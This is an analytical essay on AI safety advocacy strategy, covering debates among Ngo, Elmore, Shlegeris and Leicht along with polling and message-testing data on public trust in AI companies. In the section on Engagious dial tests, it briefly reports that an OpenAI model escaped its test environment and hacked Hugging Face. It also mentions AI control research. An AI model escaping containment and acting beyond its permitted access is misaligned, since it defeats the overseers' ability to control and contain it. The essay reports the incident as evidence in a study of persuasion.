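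Finally, he claimed that people who took advanced AI seriously early could gain far more power as it became important, but that the fight over AI would also attract people who are extremely good at winning such fights. Strategies that rely on power would therefore become harder to carry out.

Ngo recommended working on things that outsiders could recognise as legitimate, such as informing the public and preventing concentrations of power, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI. He later added that nobody should think it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because this belief leads people to try to control everyone else, provoke a backlash, and then seek more control.

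Although Ngo worked at a company, much of his argument is against the inside game, especially quietly placing allies in companies and ministries. He does not urge advocates to fight the companies either. His evidence is suggestive at best, because many of the critics on his list had other motives. Supporters of open-source AI, for instance, would have fought limits on releasing models even if the people proposing those limits had no money or connections. To find out whether power itself puts people off, someone would have to hold the policy fixed and vary who proposes it.

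*Pragmatisation the way forward*, a response to a later post by Ngo, argues that the field should work with money and power instead of trying to reform its own norms. Ngo has since pointed to how concentrated both have become. He wrote that Anthropic is now implicitly the cultural, financial and leadership centre of effective altruism. That movement, which aims to do as much good as possible, supplied much of AI safety's early money and talent.

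### Elmore's case for pressure from outside

Elmore's 2023 argument began with how the inside game looks to outsiders. Most people do not find it intuitive that someone would help build a dangerous technology to protect us from it. When they see safety advocates take jobs at AI companies, they may conclude that the danger is small, or that the advocates are insincere or seeking rules that favour their employers. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, made a similar point in a survey of safety experts that Transformer quotes. He said that if people "super concerned about climate change" had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

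Some jobs do not fit this pattern. Nobody suspects an aircraft maker's safety engineers of thinking that crashes are harmless, and Alexander mentions aeroplanes as the comparison that people at the AI companies probably have in mind. The comparison works less well for someone who says that the project may kill everyone and that nobody knows how to prevent it, because people would expect an engineer who thought that about an aircraft to ground it. So Elmore's premise probably applies more to advocates who speak of extinction than to those who speak of fixable faults.

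Elmore's next premise was that people who are paid by the industry, or simply spend time around it, take on its assumptions. She thought this had already happened, citing the beliefs that AI must be safe enough to build because other technologies turned out to be, that only the companies' own systems can solve the safety problem, and that cooperating for access is the best way to work on it. She predicted that cooperation would mostly fail to bring the movement the influence it hoped for, because the companies had little reason beyond kindness to do what it wanted.

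Elmore also wanted the companies to have to prove that advanced AI was safe, instead of critics having to prove that it was dangerous. She proposed a global, indefinite pause on the most advanced models until the companies could do so. The demand is short, most people can understand it, and it makes not building the technology the starting point of the discussion. It leaves the wording of a law to legislators, whom she expected to rewrite any proposal anyway.

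The obvious difficulty is deciding what would count as proof. Another, which Elmore herself raised, is that if a pause limited computing power while researchers kept improving their methods, the first big training run afterwards might produce a sudden and dangerous jump in ability. She suggested allowing scheduled increases in computing power to prevent this, and still thought the time gained would be worth it.

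Elmore did not want all advocates to stop working from the inside. She expected outside pressure to make moderate insiders look more reasonable, which is known as a radical flank effect.

### Shlegeris on working as a moderate

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) accepts part of the worry about capture but thinks campaigning harms people's judgement more than cooperating with companies does. He calls people who seek costly restrictions on AI "radicals", and gives PauseAI and MIRI as examples. "Moderates" look for safety measures that a company could adopt on a small budget, and for ways to raise that budget a little.

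Shlegeris argues that advocates' audiences affect how carefully they think. He spends much of his time trying to persuade employees of AI companies, who know the subject and would notice if he were bluffing. They attack the weak points in his arguments and teach him things, and he can see whether they do what he asks. Radicals, he says, mostly address politicians and the public, who know less, pay attention only briefly, and respond to confidence. Radicals have to think about which messages will spread and which allies they must not offend, and they seldom find out whether anyone acted on their advice. He says that many of them seem sloppy and out of touch with reality as a result.

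He does not present this as a reason to trust the companies. He describes them as full of intelligent and often well-meaning people, yet "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world" out of ignorance, greed and personal ambition. He works with them from the outside and thinks that working inside one poses a substantial risk to a person's judgement. He also does not claim that moderates have the better strategy overall.

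Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the social circle of moderates selects for beliefs that sound moderate. He cited a 2020 forecast from Open Philanthropy whose middle estimate for human-level AI was around 2050. Other commenters objected that the forecast had very wide margins, with about a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and that a person can adopt a moderate strategy without moderate beliefs. Another critic compared Shlegeris to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Measures that are cheap for a company are easier to reason about than a transformation of AI governance, so good feedback on those measures may not help with governance. This objection seems to me more serious, but it concerns the choice of problem and does not refute Shlegeris's observation about audiences.

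Readers raised two further points in the discussion thread *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*. One was that the better you know people, the harder it becomes to see them as doing harm, and that this may be the root of regulatory capture. The other was that moderates cannot speak freely about the companies because they have relationships to protect. The reply was that this constraint is real but mild, since a moderate can be blunt in private, even in quite large groups. That may protect the moderate's own thinking, but it doesn't help the public, which hears only the careful version.

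The organiser of PauseAI UK also asked in the thread whether talking to company staff had ever succeeded. The reply was that companies were researching AI control, meaning methods to stop an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to, and that some, such as Google DeepMind in its safety plan, planned to use these methods. This is a real result, though plans can change, as the promises to pause did.

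### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and politics, objects more to campaigning's effect on policy than to its effect on campaigners. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argues that a popular movement needs simple demands that stay the same, because its members experience a change of goal as betrayal. But useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of computing power, would by now be defending something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall.

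Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. Few people will march for a complicated argument about loss of control, so organisers will have to draw on anger about jobs, inequality, the environment and big technology companies. Those causes have simpler stories and larger constituencies. When these causes and the safety advocates want different things, he expects the safety advocates to lose.

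A movement that donors have visibly paid for might also make existing support for AI regulation less credible. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht credits this to opposition that senators believed was genuine. If donors had spent the previous months organising that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed the calls to Congress as manufactured. The same donors also fund the field's research and policy groups, so the public would struggle to tell the experts from the protesters. He instead recommends narrow groups that represent a real constituency, like the youth organisation Encode or artists worried about copyright.

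The attack on shared funding is strong because a few donors do support much of the field. The claim about takeover is harder to assess because it assumes that the advocates could otherwise have kept the issue to themselves. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that whichever organised constituencies take part will shape the law. If safety advocates stay away from politics, he said, lawmakers will leave their concerns out. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to ordinary people, wants them to "run full speed ahead" towards parents worried about their children and towns worried about data centres. A 2025 poll found extinction at the bottom of the public's list of AI worries, so on this view advocates can get it heard only by joining with other causes.

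The dispute became more concrete in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), called the alliance behind such ideas a "horseshoe" because it joined the populist left and the populist right without the centre. He doubted that it could ever win 60 votes in the Senate, but he worried more about what would happen if it succeeded. A coalition with safety advocates as the junior partner, he argued, would do the easy part, a halt in the United States, and put off the hard part, an international treaty. Computing power, money and talent would then move abroad, where American voters could not influence how they were used.

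*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* (2026) answers that an anti-AI movement is coming whatever Leicht wants, and that safety advocates should join and steer it. It predicts that the national security establishment would resist a purely American pause, and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht replied that this requires officials who can delay a popular law while they negotiate with other countries, but who are not inclined or able to block it entirely. He agreed that the movement would happen but objected to linking existential risk to it, because he thought safety advocates would damage their own reputation without having enough influence to get the details right.

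The two sides differ mainly over how precise a policy has to be before it helps. People who think any slowdown gives useful extra time can accept clumsy allies and a crude law, such as the bare halt to data centres that some safety advocates would support, while people who think a crude law makes matters worse can't accept either.

A fight over federal law in mid-2026 gives some support to Leicht's fear. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bill to apply the strongest state safety rules nationwide and override many other state laws on AI development. Leicht writes in *The Flood* (2026) that prominent safety groups rejected it outright, and that one ran advertisements against Trahan that ignored the bill's safety provisions and linked the loss of state laws to school shootings. He attributes this partly to their alliance with unions and child-safety groups, which would never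 have traded state laws for narrow safety gains. But Leicht liked the draft, and he admits that it would probably have failed anyway and that waiting for a better deal was not unreasonable.

The populists did better in the midterm elections. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, and that all 11 candidates whom populist AI groups spent money to defeat lost. The groups chose their targets, however, and some of the 11 may have been losing already. The ballot measures are firmer evidence that hostility to the industry wins votes. But they concerned buildings near voters' homes, so they tell us little about whether those voters would support rules to prevent humans from losing control of AI.

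### The fear of polarisation

Many advocates on both sides of these arguments fear that AI safety will become like climate change in the United States, where a voter's party predicts their opinion. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs". In 2023, Elmore imagined Donald Trump saying he wanted to "Pause AI". In her scenario, the phrase would immediately come to signal loyalty to him, and his opponents would grow more open to faster development. She thought AI would become political whatever advocates did, and that a broad coalition was the best protection because people could not easily identify it with one party.

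In a comment on Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, a reader who reviewed the essay years later went further. The reviewer argued that American voters are so thoroughly sorted by party that any issue they care about enough will split them. If so, advocates cannot make voters care more about AI safety and also keep it bipartisan, and have to decide how much division they will accept in return for attention.

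Leicht, in *Seductive Salience* (2026), worries about volatility more than division. Once voters care about AI, he expects politicians to attach it to whatever they were already fighting about, so a safety bill could pass or fail because of inflation. He would keep policies that need precision out of public attention for as long as possible. He admits that this delays the public's say and that it troubles him, but he argues that elected representatives can legitimately try to solve a problem first and face the voters afterwards. He also rejects the comparison with the long fight against tobacco companies, because safety advocates now have plenty of money and reasonable officials to talk to.

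In the forum post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues for worrying less about polarization, because a politician who adopts a popular position gains support and the position loses none. Trump retreated on tariffs under fierce partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular. When Sanders opposed a brand of surveillance camera, many right-wingers said that they disliked him but agreed. These cases are hand-picked, and climate change does not fit the theory well, but they show that partisan attacks do not always harden the other side.

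Polls from autumn 2026 show that Democrats and Republicans differ over AI but do not take opposite sides. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

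The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports on a mid-September Politico poll of 2,064 adults, grouped as left or right by their 2024 vote. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In total, 72% on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk of this. On the left, 58% supported a pause in AI development. On the right, slightly more people supported a pause (44%) than wanted development to continue (40%). The two sides differed nearly as much over the danger as over the pause.

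Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's own explanation for the split, which is that Trump's voters care more about staying ahead of other countries, including China. If that is right, how advocates describe the companies may matter less to Republicans than whether a proposal would also bind China. Leicht notes that some Democratic moderates raised the same concern, branding the data centre bill "China First" within hours.

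None of these polls followed the same people over time, so they cannot show whether campaigning widened the gap. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* comes closer, with an experiment in several countries that tested competing political accounts of what AI and automation do to the economy. The accounts moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less willing to take part in political action and less likely to back the most extreme petitions, so polarisation fell. This result is reassuring for people who fear division but discouraging for those who hope to build a movement. A warning about extinction might work differently from these economic accounts.

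Leicht suggests hedging by having many separate safety groups, each able to make the case in terms that suit one political camp. A hawkish group could then talk to Republicans about security while a labour group talked to Democrats about corporate power, and a scandal at one would do less harm to the others. The drawback would be more public quarrels between safety groups.

### Premises that evidence could test

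Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether companies ought to bear the burden of proof and how long representatives may fairly keep an issue away from voters. Experiments can't settle these questions. Nobody can check in advance whether a crude pause would be worse than no pause, either. The premises below, however, are claims about how people and companies behave, and each could turn out to be false.

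| Premise | Who relies on it | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Shaming slows the careful companies and hands the lead to careless ones | Alexander | Compare the pace and safety spending of companies that campaigners did and did not target |
| Open hostility costs safety researchers their access to models | Alexander; Elmore expects the reverse | See whether companies drop outside evaluators after campaigns against them |
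| Hostility puts AI researchers off safety work | Alexander | Survey students and researchers before and after a prominent campaign |
| People resist groups that gather power, whatever their motives | Ngo | Present one proposal as coming from groups with different wealth and connections |
| A warning is less convincing from someone who works for an AI company | Elmore | Give the same warning to a current employee, a former employee and an outsider |
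| Working closely with companies softens people's judgement of them | Elmore; Shlegeris partly agrees | Record researchers' views before they start and again some years later |
| Campaigners lose touch with the facts faster than moderates do | Shlegeris | Have both groups make forecasts about AI and score them |
| Allies with other grievances push extinction risk out of the resulting laws | Leicht | Compare a coalition's first demands with the bills it ends up supporting |
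| Lawmakers discount public support once they learn that donors organised it | Leicht | Show legislative staff the same letters with and without the name of the funder |
| A partisan champion turns the other party's voters against a measure | De Simone and Elmore; garrison disagrees | Describe one bill with a Democratic sponsor, a Republican sponsor or none |

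## Opinion surveys on trust in AI companies and in those who warn about them

Advocates who attack AI companies and those who work with them both make assumptions about what the public already thinks of the industry. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most people distrust it but know little about individual companies. People trust independent scientists more, though many trust nobody.

### What people think of the companies

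AI companies are less popular in Britain than arms manufacturers. Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reported in early October that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 64% for social media companies, 52% for arms makers and 50% for Big Tech. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular than AI companies. Campaigners who portray AI as a harmful industry therefore have most of the British public with them, but not yet to the degree that anti-smoking campaigners do. The results appeared within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so September's warnings may have pushed the figure up.

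People who use AI every day are the exception in viewing AI companies more favourably (41%) than unfavourably (34%). Among non-users, 76% had an unfavourable opinion. Using the products may make people like the companies, or people who dislike the companies may refuse to use the products. If use does improve opinions, hostility could fade as more people take up AI.

Many people in the United States have no opinion of companies that work only on AI. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which the polling firm Blue Rose Research prepared for the climate coalition America Is All In, includes an online survey of 4,655 people conducted on 19 and 20 December 2025.

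| Company | Favourable | Unfavourable | Had not heard enough to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| Amazon | 76% | 21% | 3% |
| Facebook | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| X (Twitter) | 32% | 48% | 19% |
| OpenAI | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| xAI | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Anthropic | 8% | 13% | 79% |

Among people who had an opinion of each company, 38% viewed Anthropic favourably, compared with 45% for OpenAI and 25% for xAI. Anthropic's net favourability of −5 points was slightly better than OpenAI's −7 only because so few people had an opinion of Anthropic.

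These figures pose a problem for advocates who sort the companies into better and worse ones, because many Americans are unfamiliar with them. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave its highest safety grade to a company that four in five Americans had not known well enough to judge six months earlier. The consultancy Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 US adults between 23 March and 3 April 2026. Its report, *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), found that most had little to say about particular AI companies because they could not tell them apart.

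A memorable choice by a company can change what people think of it. Several people Slingshot interviewed praised Anthropic for its position on military and surveillance uses. Slingshot later told respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and people in both parties approved.

Google develops some of the most capable AI models, yet 78% of Americans like it, probably because they know it for its search engine. A campaign against "AI companies" can therefore draw on existing dislike, while a campaign against Google would have to create it. But people can like a company without trusting it with AI. In Blue Rose Research's polling, only 27% had some or a lot of trust in technology companies to develop AI to do the right thing. When the firm asked whom people trusted to protect communities from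 the harmful effects of data centres, Big Tech companies came last with 26%. Oil and gas companies got 49%, so the protesters who compare AI companies to Exxon are comparing them to an industry that people trust more on this question.

Opinion looks more evenly divided in a survey by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to mobilise over AI. The foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). In it, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) adds that only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Despite the distrust of developers, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and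 unemployment as a problem.

### Whom people believe about the risks

Democrats and Republicans worry about AI to a similar degree but differ widely in how much they trust scientists. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Public Engagement with Scientists* (Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) combined three online surveys of 7,066 US adults from September and October 2025. It found that 51.1% agreed that scientists act in the public's best interests, including 68.3% of Democrats, 42.8% of independents and 35.4% of Republicans.

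The same University of Wisconsin group surveyed 2,519 people about AI in October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans put AI in the top two categories of risk to society. People who scored low on deference to science were slightly more likely to do so (52.9%) than people who scored high (48.4%). A scientist who warns about AI can therefore expect many Republicans to share the worry but doubt the scientist.

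Mackey and colleagues also asked people to choose between two roles for scientists: 57.2% said scientists should take an active part in policy debates about scientific issues, and 42.8% said they should establish the facts and stay out. About half (51.5%) thought scientists had too little influence on policy, and a fifth thought they had too much. But only 34.4% agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public. On these figures, the public is more likely to accept researchers testifying about what AI systems do than telling people what they ought to want.

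These questions were about scientists in general, and AI researchers may be rated lower. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that Americans viewed AI science and its scientists less favourably than science and scientists as a whole.

Few surveys ask separately about researchers inside AI companies, although the argument over whether safety advocates should work there depends partly on how the public sees those researchers. A 2022 report from the University of Wisconsin-Madison asked people whom they trusted to keep society's best interest in mind in the development of AI. Industry scientists had the trust of 17.8%, less than university scientists (23.2%) but about twice as much as Facebook (9.5%) or Congress (8.5%). The report predates ChatGPT, and few people then had reason to think about who employed AI researchers.

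The more recent *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. University researchers and international bodies came first, and researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists also did well. The survey cannot update the earlier comparison because it treated "AI company executives and engineers" as one category, which put a worried safety researcher at OpenAI in the same group as its chief executive.

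One in five respondents trusted nobody on AI safety. The share was 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact and 35% among people who had never used AI. Many of the most worried people may therefore distrust safety advocates too, even though advocates might expect them to be their easiest audience. The 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do trusted company insiders as much as they trusted university researchers.

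Elon Musk is the best-known person who both warns about AI and builds it. Slingshot Strategies quoted him as calling AI an existential risk and far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked, "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?" A majority did not. Several respondents pointed out, unprompted, that he was warning about AI while building it. Holly Elmore expected people to react this way when safety advocates take jobs at AI companies.

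Respondents could have believed Musk's warning without trusting him with the risk, so their answers do not show that they disbelieved it. The warning did make an impression on many people. Musk is also an unusual case because people have such strong feelings about him. Their opinions of his chatbot, Grok, depended mostly on what they already thought of him. An unknown engineer who gave the same warning would not meet that loyalty or hostility.

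Companies face a similar suspicion when they propose rules for themselves. For Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), the polling firm surveyed 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, at its own expense. It asked why AI companies had proposed regulations for their industry:

- 43% said mainly to benefit the companies
- 15% said equally out of public interest and self-interest
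- 9% said mainly to protect the public
- 33% were not sure or did not know enough

Verasight attached an explanation to the first answer, that the companies shape regulation in their own favour. This may have persuaded some respondents who had never heard of regulatory capture, but the gap between 43% and 9% is too large for that to explain all of it. Publicising a company's endorsement of a bill will probably not reassure many voters, though the endorsement may still matter to legislators.

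### Who should write the rules

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) investigated how much people want governments to take over from companies, which can't be inferred from distrust of companies alone. In a conjoint experiment in December 2025, they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between packages whose features varied at random.

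Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, researchers can measure the separate effect of each one by comparing how often people chose proposals with and without it.

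People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. Government authorship raised the likelihood only about a quarter as much. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authorities, but Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. On AI in the workplace, respondents as a whole had no clear preference between the two. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) finds that trust in governments to regulate AI is highest in Southeast Asia, so results from Britain and America may not hold elsewhere.

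Before Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" at an average of 5.28 out of 7. Support for regulation was higher among people who saw AI as a risk and among those who knew more about AI. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference.

People who trusted technology firms still leaned towards having government write the rules, but their preference was slightly weaker. Distrust of the companies may therefore be linked more to who people think should regulate AI than to whether they think anyone should. If so, attacks on the companies would be more useful for arguing against self-regulation than for arguing against people who want no rules at all. However, Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan these analyses in advance and call them exploratory.

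### How a question makes its number

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much support can vary with how pollsters frame an issue. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026 and asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for national security testing of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. When the alternative was company-led standards, 62% chose government-led standards.

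Some of this range reflects real differences between the policies. The questions about data centres allow a cleaner comparison, because the institute worded a proposed ban identically in two questions and changed only the alternative. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, compared with 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety and other standards.

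Support for stopping more powerful AI varied even more. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, but only 21% chose a ban over mandatory standards. A protest group could cite the first two figures as evidence that the public wants a pause, and a company's lobbyist could cite the third as evidence that it does not. Most of these voters seem to want some protection, and they will accept a ban if nothing milder is available.

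Questions about whether governments or companies should be in charge also produce very different results.

| Survey | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, US, January 2026 | Whether decisions about AI "should not be left alone to a small group of private tech companies" | 69% agreed, 17% disagreed, 14% were unsure |
| AI Policy Institute, US, June 2026 | Whether the government or companies should lead on safety standards | 62% government, 24% companies, 14% unsure |
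| Verasight, US, June 2026 | Who should have the final say when the two disagree about safety | 49% government, 16% companies, 35% unsure |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, seven countries, December 2025 | Which of two whole proposals they preferred | Government authorship added about 3 points |

The surveys found the same preference but differ on how strong it is. Blue Rose's respondents only had to accept or reject one appealing statement, and people tend to agree with such statements when there is nothing to weigh against them. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had to consider who wrote a proposal along with its purpose and reach, and most cared more about the purpose.

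Leaving out "not sure" answers also raises reported support. Verasight found that 89% supported requiring companies to publish safety test results, but that figure includes only people who supported or opposed the idea. In the same survey, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to judge whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to decide if a model was safe. Many people who backed publication had probably never thought about it.

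A question can instead make support harder to give by mentioning a drawback. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports research by King's College London in which two-thirds of the British public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. This is lower than Verasight's 89%, but it is better evidence of a preference that people might keep after hearing an opponent's arguments.

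Sponsors mostly influence results by deciding what to ask. America Is All In wanted to know about data centres, so Blue Rose asked about electricity bills and clean power. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey read that many AI researchers expect superhuman AI to follow quickly once AI matches human experts. The academics Lundgren and Tallberg introduced each set of proposals with descriptions of benefits and risks that were similar in length. The academic surveys also find broad support for regulation, so the sponsors did not create that support, but they may have made it look more settled than it is.

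### Whether more distrust would mean more support

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 83% among those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country and 43% among those who expected a very positive one. The survey covered 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026.

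The survey compares different people at one moment, not the same people before and after a change of mind. It therefore does not show that making optimists more pessimistic, or stirring up distrust of the companies, would raise support for regulation. Optimists and pessimists may differ in many other ways. For example, 64% of the Americans in one Blue Rose Research survey thought the country was rigged for the elite. Someone who believes this may distrust AI companies and also want strict laws, without either opinion causing the other.

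Suppose half of 1,000 adults think the system is rigged. Of these 500, 80% distrust AI companies and 80% want regulation. Of the other 500, 20% distrust the companies and 40% want regulation. Within each half, people who distrust the companies are just as likely as the rest to want regulation. A pollster would then find that 360 of the 500 people who distrust the companies want regulation (72%), compared with 240 of the 500 who trust them (48%).

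The gap of 24 points comes entirely from beliefs about the system. If a campaign persuades another 100 people to distrust AI companies and changes nothing else about those people, support for regulation stays the same. An advocate relying on the poll would have expected 24 new supporters.

Support for regulation can also lead to distrust of AI companies. A union member who wants a law to protect jobs may begin to distrust the companies when they lobby against it. Distrust that comes from a campaign may also have different effects from distrust that people have held for years, since it could spread to the government that would enforce the law or to the campaigners themselves.

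The same caution applies to Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that trust in technology firms did not predict support for regulation. They compared people who saw AI as equally risky. If distrusting a company makes people see its products as more dangerous, and this makes them want regulation, the effect of distrust would appear in the results as an effect of perceived risk. The finding therefore weakens the case for attacking the companies but doesn't refute it. Finding what raises support is also hard when most people already agree that AI needs regulation.

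Interviewing the same people again can show whether two opinions change together, which a single poll cannot. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a second round in June and July, which included 1,241 of the people from the spring. In the spring, Democrats had been more likely than Republicans both to oppose new data centres in their area (57% to 39%) and to say that the government had done too little (77% to 53%). By the second round, opposition to data centres had risen from 49% to 61% of all respondents, while the share who said "too little" had gone from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be chance.

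Even repeated interviews cannot isolate the effect of a campaign, because people hear a lot of other news in four months. To do that, researchers have to choose at random who sees a message.

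## Experiments on who delivers the warning and who is blamed

Advocates choose who delivers a warning about AI and whom to blame in it. Several organisations tested the effects of such choices between 2022 and 2026, but few changed only one thing at a time.

### Dial tests, A/B tests and randomised trials

In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial or move a slider to show, from moment to moment, how persuasive they find it. This helps speechwriters find the phrases that please or annoy an audience, but it doesn't show whether anyone has changed their mind. Someone who already wants strict AI laws may rate a speech in favour of them at 90 out of 100 and leave with the same opinion.

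In an A/B test, researchers randomly divide people into two groups, show each group a different version of a message, and ask everyone the same question. Because the groups are random, a large difference between their answers must come from the messages.

An A/B test can still mislead a campaign, because it compares the versions only with each other. Suppose 62% of the people who see version A support a law, compared with 58% of those who see version B, so the campaign adopts version A. If the test had also included a randomly assigned control group that saw no message, and 65% of that group had supported the law, the researchers would have learned that both versions reduced support.

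Campaign researchers sometimes use the terms more loosely. Some speak of A/B testing when they ask the same people a question before and after giving them information. A person's second answer may differ because of the information, but also because they have had time to think or have guessed what the researchers want to hear.

### Who delivers the warning

The research firm Engagious held dial tests on 28 and 29 July 2026 with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its script urged participants to take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

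In a second round on 13 and 20 August, Engagious dropped the three executives and instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed the catastrophic risks as fearmongering.

This comparison is weak evidence about messengers. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it also changed other parts of the script. The August version acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The full extent of the incident also came out between the two rounds. The executives' warnings might have done better in August too. Engagious does not state how many people took part or who paid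 for the work.

The July script used warnings from three company executives, while the August script used a company's own product as evidence of the danger. Conservatives may have distrusted the executives, or they may have wanted a concrete example regardless of who gave the warning. Testing the same warning from an independent scientist in July would have helped to separate these explanations, but Engagious reports no such test.

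The executives' failure to convince conservatives may not have reduced support for the campaign much. In July, participants backed six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals in the Engagious script include mandatory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures like these than "more regulation" in general. A better messenger might therefore make people more worried, and perhaps more likely to act, without adding many supporters.

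The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that has warned against federal attempts to block state AI laws, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, partly in a national sample and partly in six states. Respondents read five quotations in random order, without the speakers' names. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports how many voters agreed with each one.

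| Speaker, whose name respondents did not see | Gist of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment" and make systems that reflect justice and reverence for life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against "the working man" and in favour of a rich and powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
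| David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser | The United States should cut red tape to help its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation, not a risk to fear | 32% |

The two most popular quotations resemble two of the ways safety advocates portray AI companies. The Pope addresses the people who build AI as capable of doing better, much as advocates do when they treat the companies as colleagues. Hawley's description is closer to that of a harmful industry. The Pope's gentler statement won by 16 points, but it is also much harder to disagree with, because few people oppose justice and agreeing with Hawley requires accepting several accusations at once.

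Respondents didn't see the names, so these figures don't measure how much the Pope's authority adds to his words or how much Altman's position takes away from his. The institute could have measured this by showing the names to a random half of the respondents.

The same survey did include a randomised experiment about politicians. Each respondent considered one candidate for Congress with a randomly assigned party and position on AI. Candidates of both parties gained support if they wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children. In the 17 states where Donald Trump did best, Republican candidates lost support among both parties' voters if they favoured limits on state AI laws.

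This is mildly reassuring for advocates who fear that if a partisan politician champions their cause, the other side will turn against holding companies responsible. But Toscano and Stone advise taking people's reports about changing their vote "with a grain of salt", and child protection is probably the easiest issue on which to win support from both sides. A candidate who wanted to pause AI development might divide voters more.

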